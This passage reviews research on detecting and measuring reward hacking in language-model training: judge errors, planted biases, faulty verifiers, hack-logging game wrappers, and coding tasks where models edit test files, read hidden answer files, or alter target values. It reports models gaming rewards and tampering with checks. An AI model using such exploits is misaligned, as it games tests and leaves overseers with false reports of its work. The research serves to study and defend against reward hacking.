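A rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence of reward hacking than the rate's level, because judges make random mistakes. Every criterion that flips from rejected to accepted by accident counts as new credit, so even a policy that had stopped learning could show a rate well above zero.

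Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36.0% of them, the judge gave credit although the answer met only part of the criterion. For example, a criterion might require advice on both rest and fluids when the answer mentions only rest. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unsaid, such as the reason for avoiding antibiotics when the answer said only to avoid them. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-5.4 described each case and a smaller model assigned the categories, so the percentages depend on the two models' judgments.

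The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy was exploiting the same weaknesses more heavily instead of finding new kinds, so a developer could reasonably test a judge for these weaknesses before training starts.

To check how far the panel can be trusted, the team compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 labels per field. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a grader does on passes and on fails, with 100 as a perfect score. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak training judge scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science, but the strong one scored 80.2 and 80.1, about as well as the panel.

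That makes the 15–28% under the strong judge hard to interpret, since some of it may be hacking and some may be ordinary disagreement between graders of similar quality. The paper calls its rates lower bounds because it requires all three judges to agree, but they can all make the same error. The experts also labelled responses from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained against a judge for hundreds of steps. The evidence of hacking under the weak judge is much stronger, because the rate rose and HealthBench scores fell, although each configuration had only one training run.

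Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive. The team also tried a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which they calculated from the policy's own probabilities.

### Hidden tests and altered tasks

For code, the natural reference is a set of tests that isn't used to compute the reward. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model for 400 steps on 250 short Python problems, each with about 3 original tests and about 105 extra ones. The original tests determined the reward in one set of runs, and the extra tests did in another. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was at its long-run level within the first few steps and didn't grow. On unseen problems, the models trained on the original tests ended only 0.20 points behind those trained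 on the extra tests.

This gap existed without the model learning to exploit it. The original tests kept rewarding mistakes the model was already making before training. Zhang does not claim that the same would hold for larger models or longer training, but the experiment is a good reason to look at how a gap develops before calling it hacking.

The extra tests were also imperfect. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them confirmed real bugs in 47.57%. Many of the other failures came from quirks in the test suites. Counting every disagreement as a hack would have given roughly twice the true number.

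Logic puzzles allow a neater check, because the developer can change the puzzle without changing the correct answer. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them. A correct rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can also pass the ordinary check by listing the answers, such as "train0 goes east, train1 goes west."

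The method, isomorphic perturbation testing, rechecks the model's original answer after renaming all the trains and cars but keeping their colours and other properties the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. An answer that passes the original check and fails the renamed one is a shortcut. Some shortcuts were harder to spot by eye because they looked like general rules but contained lists of particular cars.

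On the hardest 250 puzzles, GPT-5 Nano solved 3% properly and used a shortcut on another 184, so the ordinary check would have passed it on about three-quarters of them. GPT-5 used only 4 shortcuts across all 1,000 puzzles. None of the models without RLVR training used any, but neither did two of the three Olmo models with it. The researchers also could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models, so the comparison between models cannot establish whether RLVR caused the shortcuts.

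Helff and colleagues' training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in the verifier used for the reward. When the ordinary check provided the reward, the rewards from the original and renamed puzzles stayed close until about step 250 and then separated. After 500 steps they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. When the renamed check provided the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

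Renaming works because the developer knows that a proper rule cannot depend on a train's name, which the ordinary verifier doesn't take into account. It catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A long rule that described each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths would survive the renaming without capturing the pattern. Many tasks also have no such clean transformation. It isn't obvious how to rename the parts of a medical question and be sure that the right answer stays the same.

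### When the reference shares the proxy's flaw

A stronger judge can apply a rubric more accurately, but it cannot enforce a requirement that the rubric leaves out. To test for such omissions, Mahmoud's team asked the three panel judges to compare the base model's answers with those of the medical model trained under the strong judge. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

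On seven-point scales, the judges without a rubric found the trained model more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). This is unsurprising, because a model can collect most of the rubric reward by saying more. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% went to criteria that checked facts or penalised unwanted content.

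The instructions for judging without a rubric were sensible, but they counted against the kind of answer the rubric encouraged, so the 78.4% figure is not neutral. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. No human experts made this comparison, so it's unclear how often doctors would have preferred the base model. Still, a developer who checked only with better judges and the same rubric would have missed a serious disagreement about quality.

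This also weakens HealthBench as an independent check. Its questions are different and its rubrics were written by physicians, but about 76% of the rubric weight is also for including something in the answer. The strong-judge model's good score there therefore doesn't rule out that its answers became bloated.

### How many answers to audit

A developer who doubts every automatic reference can pay an expert to audit some accepted responses. In Moya and colleagues' proofs, an audit eliminates every possible labelling that disagrees with the expert's verdict.

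The number of audits needed to find a hack depends on the hacked share, q. One randomly chosen accepted response is not a hack with probability 1 − q, so n independent choices all miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. At a hacked share of 1%, 299 audits bring this just below 5%:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

The developer then has a 95% chance of finding at least one hack.

| Hacked share | Audits for a 95% chance of finding a hack |
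|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of random responses a developer must audit for a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack is roughly 3 divided by the hacked share. If the developer audits 299 responses and finds no hacks, they can be fairly confident that the share is below 1%, but not that it is zero. At the untrained LeetCode model's rate of 0.09%, they would need to audit more than 3,300 responses for the same 95% chance.

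Estimating the share of responses that are hacks is a different task from finding one hack. If 90 of 300 audited responses are hacks, the estimate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With only 30 audits and the same rate of hacks, the margin would be about 16 points.

These figures assume that the developer samples accepted responses randomly and independently from the current policy. Sixteen responses to one prompt are not independent samples. Zhang's tests accepted the same wrong program every time it appeared, and the errors were concentrated in certain problems, so auditing many responses to a few prompts could miss them entirely. Spreading the audits over as many prompts as possible is safer. An audit at step 100 is also weak evidence about the policy at step 400, and 299 audits at each of 20 checkpoints would require almost 6,000 expert judgements.

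The calculation also assumes that the expert always recognises a hack. An expert who catches only half would need 598 audits instead of 299. Answers from a model trained to get high scores from a judge may well be the ones an expert finds hardest to fault.

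## Training runs where the true score is known

Even a good reference score may be wrong about a real training run. Researchers studying reward hacking itself can avoid this problem by deliberately building an error into the reward. They then know how much of each score comes from the error and can record it from the first step. In coding tasks, they might plant a leaked answer file or a bug in the tests. When a judge scores the work, they can give the judge a bias they choose.

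### An ordinary judge plus a known bias

Wang and colleagues did this in their study of rubrics, using a setup they call CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). An ordinary LLM judge scores each response against the rubric, from 0 to 1. A second judge looks for one chosen feature, such as self-praise, and returns 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

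proxy reward = ordinary score + α × bias bonus

The policy trains on the total, while the researchers record the two parts separately. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so a response that got 0.6 from the ordinary judge and praised itself would earn 1.1 and beat a response that got 0.9 without self-praise.

Qwen3-4B was the policy, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The team used two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests how well a model follows detailed instructions. They tested four biases separately on each dataset, for a total of eight training runs. The lexical bias rewarded particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone bias rewarded blessings and other warm phrases, and the self-praise bias rewarded responses that explicitly praised themselves. The format bias rewarded a rigid layout, which on VerInstruct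 meant three clearly marked parts.

Both totals use the same ordinary score, so subtracting it from the proxy leaves exactly α times the bonus, and the ordinary judge's mistakes cancel out. If α is 0.5, an average gap of 0.10 means the second judge found the feature in 20% of responses. The gap between two independent judges is harder to interpret because it also includes every other disagreement between them.

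### Dating the onset

Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking with two signals. The first is the average gap between the proxy and ordinary scores. The second is shortcut prevalence, the percentage of high-scoring responses (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99) that contain the shortcut according to fixed text-matching rules. They smooth both signals over five steps and look for the first step at which both have reached a threshold.

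Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they used three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the twelve pairs gives a candidate onset. The most frequent candidate becomes the reference onset, with ties going to the earlier step, and the earliest and latest candidates form an interval around it.

Suppose the gap reaches 0.08 at step 110, 0.10 at step 120 and 0.12 at step 130. Prevalence reaches 15% at step 110 and rises by another 5 points every ten steps, so it reaches 30% at step 140. Each candidate is the later of the two crossing points:

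| | Prevalence 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 0.08 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Gap 0.10 | 120 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Gap 0.12 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 140 |

Step 130 appears five times, more than any other, so the reference onset is 130 and the interval is 110 to 140.

To check that people could see the shortcuts, five of the researchers rated the shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 responses from four of the runs, without knowing which training step each response came from. All five agreed on 85 responses, and in 34 of the other 35 their ratings differed by only one level. This shows that people can recognise the shortcuts, but it cannot confirm the exact step at which a shortcut began. Wang and colleagues call this onset an operational reference and do not claim it is an absolute human ground truth.

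### Hacking in six of the eight runs

| Dataset | Bias | Onset | Interval | Odds ratio | In-domain benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
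| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

In these six runs, the proxy reward kept climbing while the ordinary score fell or levelled off. In five of them, the step reported as the onset is the earliest candidate, so it tends to be early. For the format bias, the strictest thresholds put the onset 142 steps later.

The benchmark for the VerInstruct models is IFBench, another test of instruction following. The untrained model scored 31.7 on it, and a model trained with the ordinary judge alone scored 33.3. All three hacked models scored below both. On HealthBench, where the corresponding scores were 42.8 and 47.4, only the self-praise model scored below the untrained one. The other two stayed above the untrained model but lost most of the gain from training.

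Anyone relying on a general benchmark could easily have missed the damage. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct self-praise model scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained with the ordinary judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's evaluator also favored the hacked style.

The tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench produced no hacking. The researchers think these behaviours were too rare in those domains for the policy to find them in the time available, but they did not train for longer to check.

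### How soon the policy finds a bias

Wang and colleagues explain the different onsets by how a biased feature relates to good work early in training. They measure this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps:

odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful responses ÷ odds of the feature among the rest

The odds of a feature are the share of responses with it divided by the share without it. A response counts as successful if its ordinary score is above 0.5. If 5.6% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the odds ratio would be about 0.53.

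Biases with lower odds ratios emerged later. Features that often accompany good answers are reinforced along with them, whereas a feature that appears mostly in bad answers has to overcome their lower ordinary scores. The early biases had odds ratios close to 1, so the ordinary reward did little to reinforce them, but it also didn't hold them back as it did self-praise.

Within each dataset, the three biases fall in the predicted order. This would happen by chance in both datasets about once in 36 times, so the evidence is suggestive but thin. The team's extra runs with other values of α weaken it. They report that the relationship held at every value, but at α = 0.3 the HealthBench lexical run had a lower odds ratio than the VerInstruct format run (0.79 against 0.88) and a much earlier onset (step 133 against 316). The same reversal occurred at α = 1. The two runs used different datasets,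 which may explain the reversal, but if so, the odds ratio cannot predict onsets across tasks.

An odds ratio also says nothing about how common a feature is. A policy cannot learn a trick it never produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, build frequency into their prediction, which they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

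With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A trick that appears in 1% and succeeds 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The policy should therefore exploit the first trick sooner, even though the second fools the judge more reliably.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with existing LLM judges, which have flaws that nobody planted. Some of them accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. A rule-based checker, which was not used for reward, supplied the true verdicts. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced such answers by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of 14 known patterns at different rates.

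The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of those runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often was exploited first in 2.

All 12 runs used hard problems, where an accepted trick got about 2.6 times the GRPO advantage it would get on the easy problems, because fewer responses in its group succeeded. But some of the easy problems came from a different source, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the difference.

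In CHERRL, the second judge gives reward whenever it detects a feature, so differences in exposure would come mainly from how often the starting model produces that feature. This fits the researchers' explanation for the two runs without hacking. Frequency and the odds ratio could both matter, but six hacked runs are too few to separate their effects.

### How fast a discovered bias spreads

In every CHERRL run except the one with the format bias, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after hacking began. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rigid layout was hard for the small policy to produce. To test this, they asked the untrained Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the lexical feature every time, the tone feature in 98.67% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the required format in only 66%.

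A larger bonus made both hacks start earlier, moving the onset from step 133 to step 70 for the lexical hack and from step 316 to step 262 for the format hack. It did not make the format hack spread faster. With α at 0.3, 0.5 or 1, the format hack's prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, while the lexical hack's prevalence on HealthBench rose from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one slow bias in one dataset. The format bias also had a lower odds ratio than the lexical and tone biases, and following an explicit request for a layout is different from finding that layout by chance during training. A better test would use several layouts of increasing difficulty with the same bonus.

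### An exact check of every rollout

An LLM still assigns CHERRL's ordinary score, but answers in the access-control task used by Arunkumar and colleagues can be checked exactly. In this task, the model explains why a policy allowed or blocked an AI agent's request, such as sending an email. The policies are written as code, and ten features describe each request, including the user's role, the kind of data involved and any previous violations. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can try them all.

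For each decision, the program finds every minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of features that determines the decision regardless of the other features' values, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed. The true score is the harmonic mean (F1) of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to a minimal sufficient reason, and recall is the share of a complete reason that the explanation covers.

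One hacked explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, for a true score of 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375, or about 0.55. The training verifier gave the explanation a perfect 1.00 because it checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and citing every feature always passes that check.

The researchers built seven kinds of faulty verifier and trained Qwen3-4B against each for 150 steps. They also scored the same rollouts with the exact check, but didn't use those scores in training. Two control runs used the exact score as the reward. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher. All runs started from a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores for one verifier, they come from two random seeds.

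| Verifier | Fault | Average error | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (control) | None | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant extra reasons | Too generous | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Rewards coverage but not precision | Too generous | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks just "allow" or "block" | Too generous | 0.453 | 0.714 |
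| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | Too generous | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | Too strict | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | Uses an LLM to find the cited reasons | Too strict | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| 5% noise | Misreads features at random | Too strict | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | Same, more often | Too strict | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | Same, more often still | Too strict | 0.351 | 0.641 |

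Hacking was clearest with the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers. The average number of cited features grew from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The outcome-only verifier instead gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, because nearly every response stated the right decision and whole groups got the same reward.

Heavy verifier noise lowered the true score about as much as hacking did, but the noisy verifiers gave the final models scores that were too low. A falling true score alone is therefore not enough to diagnose reward hacking. The optimiser can also lower the true score. With an earlier training recipe that did not limit the size of updates, the true score fell to 0.083 in a run with 15% noise, and to 0.401 even in a run with the exact reward.

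The LLM judge scored the starting model's explanations at 0.884 when the true score was 0.731, so the researchers informally expected hacking, but the trained model ended level with the controls. The judge ranked explanations well, and GRPO depends mainly on ranking within a group. However, this was one run with one judge, and the two controls ended 0.067 apart, so small differences between single runs mean little.

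### What failed to replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the damage in a formula:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

Damage is how far a run's final true score falls below the average of the exact controls. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that were too generous and 0.77 for those that were too strict. In the first sufficiency run, 54.7% of steps had a learning signal, so the formula gives damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.207. The measured damage was 0.204. This match is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because the researchers fitted the constants to 13 runs that included this one.

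They then rewrote the training code in another framework and repeated the experiments with different settings and a second small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten new comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven. The drops were smaller than before, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The new values of β were 0.565 and 0.175. Generous verifiers still did more harm for the same selection error, but nobody could have used the original formula to predict how much.

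The team varied the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision of the model and of its trainable part, and the amount of training, but none of these explained why the damage had shrunk. One of their predictions did hold. When they gave Phi-3.5-mini a better start, the damage rose from 0.017, which was indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087. A policy may need some competence at a task before it can exploit the verifier.

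In a test on 14 real public access policies, none of the four faulty verifiers had a clear effect. The sufficiency verifier's damage was 0.033, with a standard error of 0.043. The researchers do not count this null result as a replication because the task was so easy.

They also tested the models trained on artificial policies on five of the real policies. The hacked model had the highest average F1, 0.779 against 0.740 and 0.745 for the two controls, although the differences were within the margin of error. It still cited nearly every feature. The real policies have fewer features, so citing extra ones lowers precision less, and near-perfect recall kept F1 high. Calculating a score exactly doesn't fix a formula that gives high scores to the wrong behavior. The calculation also relies on a program that identifies which features an explanation cites, and the team checked that program against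 an LLM instead of people.

### Biases that nobody planted

CHERRL's ordinary judge has its own biases, which the subtraction hides. If the policy learns to exploit one, the proxy and the ordinary score rise together and the gap doesn't change. Two of the researchers compared the judge's scores with their own ratings at 24 randomly chosen steps and found an average difference of 0.095 on the 0–1 scale. That is close enough to make a large fall in the ordinary score believable, but an average can hide a consistent error about one kind of answer.

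Such an error can have large effects. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and used an answer key to determine which answers were correct. An answer earned 1 if a judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly before training. A judge set to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers rejected eleven of those twelve. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the capitals it had known for other former states, such as Yugoslavia, that were not in the training questions.

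To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another set of a judge's verdicts, this time one with as many acceptances as the answer key would give, and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. The model refused 5% of the former capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. The loss didn't show in its overall accuracy or refusal rate. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it, because the judges shared the same error. If CHERRL's ordinary judge made an error like this, the refusals would raise its score.

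Real judges also have many biases at once, whereas each CHERRL run adds only one. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on two hacking patterns, and the two competed. The pattern with the higher exposure always came first, but in three of the four runs where the judge accepted the other pattern more often, that other pattern had taken over by step 300. A single onset date would describe such a run poorly. Dating the onset also requires knowing the planted bias, because the text-matching rules come from it. Wang and colleagues used their dates to test an AI agent that searches training logs without knowing the bias.

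The policies in all these experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models might find hacks that nobody has listed, or might already produce some of the rare ones without fine-tuning. Arunkumar and colleagues tried to include an 8-billion-parameter model, but it ran out of memory on their hardware. CHERRL's bonus was also large, worth half of the ordinary judge's scale, and the smallest that Wang and colleagues tried was 0.3. A real judge's preference might be worth only a few hundredths of a point, and these runs cannot show how long a policy would take to find one that small.

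## Environments that record each use of a loophole

In CHERRL, a second judge checked each response for the planted feature and could make mistakes. An agent that works with files and commands leaves more reliable evidence, because a program can log each time the agent opens a file or edits a test. If researchers plant the loophole themselves, they know in advance which action to look for.

Suppose an agent has six guesses to find a five-letter word, and the researchers have left the answer in a file. If the agent gets the word on its second guess, nobody can tell from the guesses alone whether it cheated or was lucky. A log showing that it opened the file just before that guess is strong evidence that it cheated. Unlike the reward, the log reflects the researchers' decision, made before the run, that reading this file is not an acceptable way to play.

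### Twenty-one games with planted hacks

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on this idea from 21 text games, including Wordle, sudoku and Battleship. They enclosed each game in a wrapper, software that handles every action the agent takes. The wrapper adds a mock file system, with commands for listing, reading, moving and writing files, but leaves the game's own reward unchanged. For each planted hack, a fixed rule returns 1 if the agent's latest action triggers the hack and 0 otherwise, so no person or LLM has to interpret the transcript.

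The benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, has four kinds of hack:

| Hack | Where it is available | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | 13 one-player games | Reading a file that contains the answer |
| Logical bug | 5 of those games | Exploiting a flaw planted in the game's code |
| Prompt reading | 8 two-player games | Reading a file that contains the opponent's instructions |
| Prompt editing | The same 8 games | Writing to a file whose text the opponent sees every turn |

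An agent may play several games in a row and remember the earlier ones, and Roth and colleagues call such a series a trajectory. They report two measures:

hack rate = share of trajectories with at least one hack

hack-free win rate = probability of winning a game, given no hack in that game

The hack rate depends on the length of the trajectory. An agent with an independent 10% chance of hacking each game would have a hack rate of 10% over single games but 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over three-game series. The hack-free win rate is meant to show how well the agent plays honestly, but it leaves out every game in which the agent hacked. If those tend to be the hard games, the rate overstates the agent's skill.

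Models probably hack most in the hard games. Roth and colleagues tested five models at five levels of difficulty, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and the hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and games. Telling the agent to follow the rules lowered the hack rate, and explicitly forbidding hacking lowered it further, though not to zero. Pressure had little effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even hacked less when the prompt raised the stakes.

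In another experiment, three models each played 20 series of ten Wordle games. They often took several games to find the answer file, but once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues therefore call hacking "addictive". A simpler explanation is that the model's context still contained the file's location and the result of opening it.

For the main comparison, each of 12 models played five three-game series in each environment. These are some of the results:

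| Model | Hidden solution | Logical bug | Prompt reading | Prompt editing | Average hack rate | Average hack-free win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% | 50.7% |
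| All 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% | 52.1% |

A model's rate on one hack does not reliably predict its rate on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely exploited the logical bugs but often read or edited its opponent's prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse. Small differences in the table mean little. Each figure for logical bugs comes from about 25 series (five in each of five games), so its standard error is roughly 9 percentage points, and 28% and 36% are not clearly different.

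### Is opening a file always a hack?

The Wordle prompt explained the rules but did not forbid the agent from reading other files. Roth and colleagues left this open on purpose, since real instructions rarely list everything an agent must not do. But the benchmark treats an agent that opens a file out of curiosity and then plays honestly the same as one that copies the answer. The curious agent has gained no undeserved reward, so its behaviour is not reward hacking in the sense used so far. A developer could separately log whether the agent opened the file, whether its next move used the contents, and whether that move earned reward.

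With logical bugs, the wrapper can record a mistake as a hack. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs and must never put a larger disk on a smaller one, but the planted bug allows this move. A weak player might make it by accident. Logical bugs have the highest average rate of the four hacks, and mistakes like this may account for some of it.

Roth and colleagues acknowledge both problems but think most of the hacks are deliberate. They give examples of written reasoning in which a model acknowledges the rules, dismisses the legitimate options and then hacks. This is good evidence that the hacks in those games were deliberate. They also cite repeated hacks, which are weaker evidence because a model that has misunderstood a rule will also keep breaking it. The hacks that occurred after the prompt had forbidden hacking are harder to explain as misunderstandings.

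### Loopholes that nobody planted

The wrapper logs only uses of the loopholes that its designers planted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code. The bugs were unintentional, so no one had written a rule to log their use. The wrapper method assumes that the original game has no such bugs, and Roth and colleagues say it is poorly suited to complex environments that may already contain some.

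A hack rate of zero means only that the agent did not use the planted loopholes. It may have used others, or it may not have found the planted ones. The researchers can put the answer file in plain view and tell the agent where it is, or they can bury it among decoys and encrypt it. The agents hacked less when the hack was harder, so any hack rate depends partly on how the test was designed.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) later applied the method to Terminal Bench, a set of realistic terminal and coding tasks. The benchmark also varies how much the prompt reveals about the hack. This tests whether a warning can prevent exploits that whoever wrote the warning did not anticipate, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

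### Two verifiers, one with a loophole

Another way to record hacks is to run every answer through two verifiers, an exploitable one that supplies the reward and a secure one whose result is recorded but does not affect the reward. The LeetCode experiment also used this method.

EleutherAI, an AI research group, built a testbed of this kind called djinn. According to EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, it has about 750 coding problems, 26 verifiers each with a different kind of loophole, and one secure verifier. Some loopholes are trivial. For example, one verifier passes any program that has a particular string in a comment. In a harder one, the verifier calculates the expected outputs from the same inputs it gave the program, so the program can change those inputs to ones with known answers. The problem descriptions contain hints, written to look like specifications, logs or error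 messages, that a model could use to work out the loophole.

The group tried to teach these hacks to Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning. They varied the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for hacks. In one run, the average gap between the two verifiers grew, but about five times more slowly than the reward.

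Even that growth was partly misleading, because many of the answers counted in the gap were genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable verifier's limited tests had missed. Suppose the exploitable verifier accepts 60 of 100 programs and the secure one accepts 45 of those 60. The gap is 15 programs, but perhaps only 5 use the planted loophole, and the other 10 fail on an input that the weaker tests leave out.

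All 15 count towards the hacked share, so treating the gap as a count of deliberate exploits would give three times the true number. A less capable model can also appear more inclined to cheat. Qwen 3 4B did well on the exploit based on poor test coverage because the programs it wrote without trying to cheat often failed on unusual inputs.

Researchers can avoid much of this by giving both verifiers the same test cases and changing only whether the program can tamper with them. A program with an ordinary bug then passes both or fails both. Researchers should also log each use of the exploit, because comparing the verifiers' results cannot identify a program that uses the loophole and also solves the problem, as 14% of responses did in the LeetCode experiment.

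After reinforcement learning gave disappointing results, EleutherAI fine-tuned models directly on 371 examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to hack, both finding about 35% of the new exploits when the prompt asked for hacks. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

### An exact check for a coding task

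Weak test coverage need not be a problem in arithmetic. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an environment based on the Countdown numbers game. A model might have to make 22 from 3, 5 and 7, and 3 × 5 + 7 would be a correct answer. It receives one file with the problem and a space for the answer, and another with the test, and it can edit both. It could change the target to 15 and submit 3 + 5 + 7, or replace the test with code that always passes.

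The proxy reward is 1 if the test file, as the model left it, accepts the answer. The true reward, which the researchers used only for measurement, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem using each number once.

They trained eight models with GRPO, and only two learned to hack. They then gave models a preliminary round of fine-tuning on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. As is common practice, they kept only the solutions that passed the test. Hacks that worked also passed, and made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples.

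That small share was enough for several models that had previously resisted hacking to learn it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, even though their hacking rates started near zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hacking rate of 96.3%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero even after the same fine-tuning, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

The researchers also fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The models generally started hacking sooner when the share of hacks was larger. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time when trained on the 5% set, which contained only 100 hacks. In the original experiment it had seen more hacks, but they were spread among many more clean examples. The proportion of hacks therefore seems to matter more than the number, at least for models this small.

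The models did not all hack in the same way. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the check in the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number and never edited the test file. A log of edits to the test file would have caught nearly all of the 7B model's hacks but none of the 3B model's, while comparing the proxy reward with the true reward caught both kinds.

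Khalifa and colleagues report that the hacking carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. They had to use an LLM to judge which solutions were cheating there, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the arithmetic check. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) later used Countdown-Code to test a training method that adds a reward learned from human demonstrations. A model trained this way was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward, with very little hacking, even though 10% of the demonstrations were hacks.

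### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Researchers can also make a task impossible to pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, for example, a changed test might pass only if the function rejects 7. A correct program then fails, so the share of tasks that a model passes is its cheating rate.

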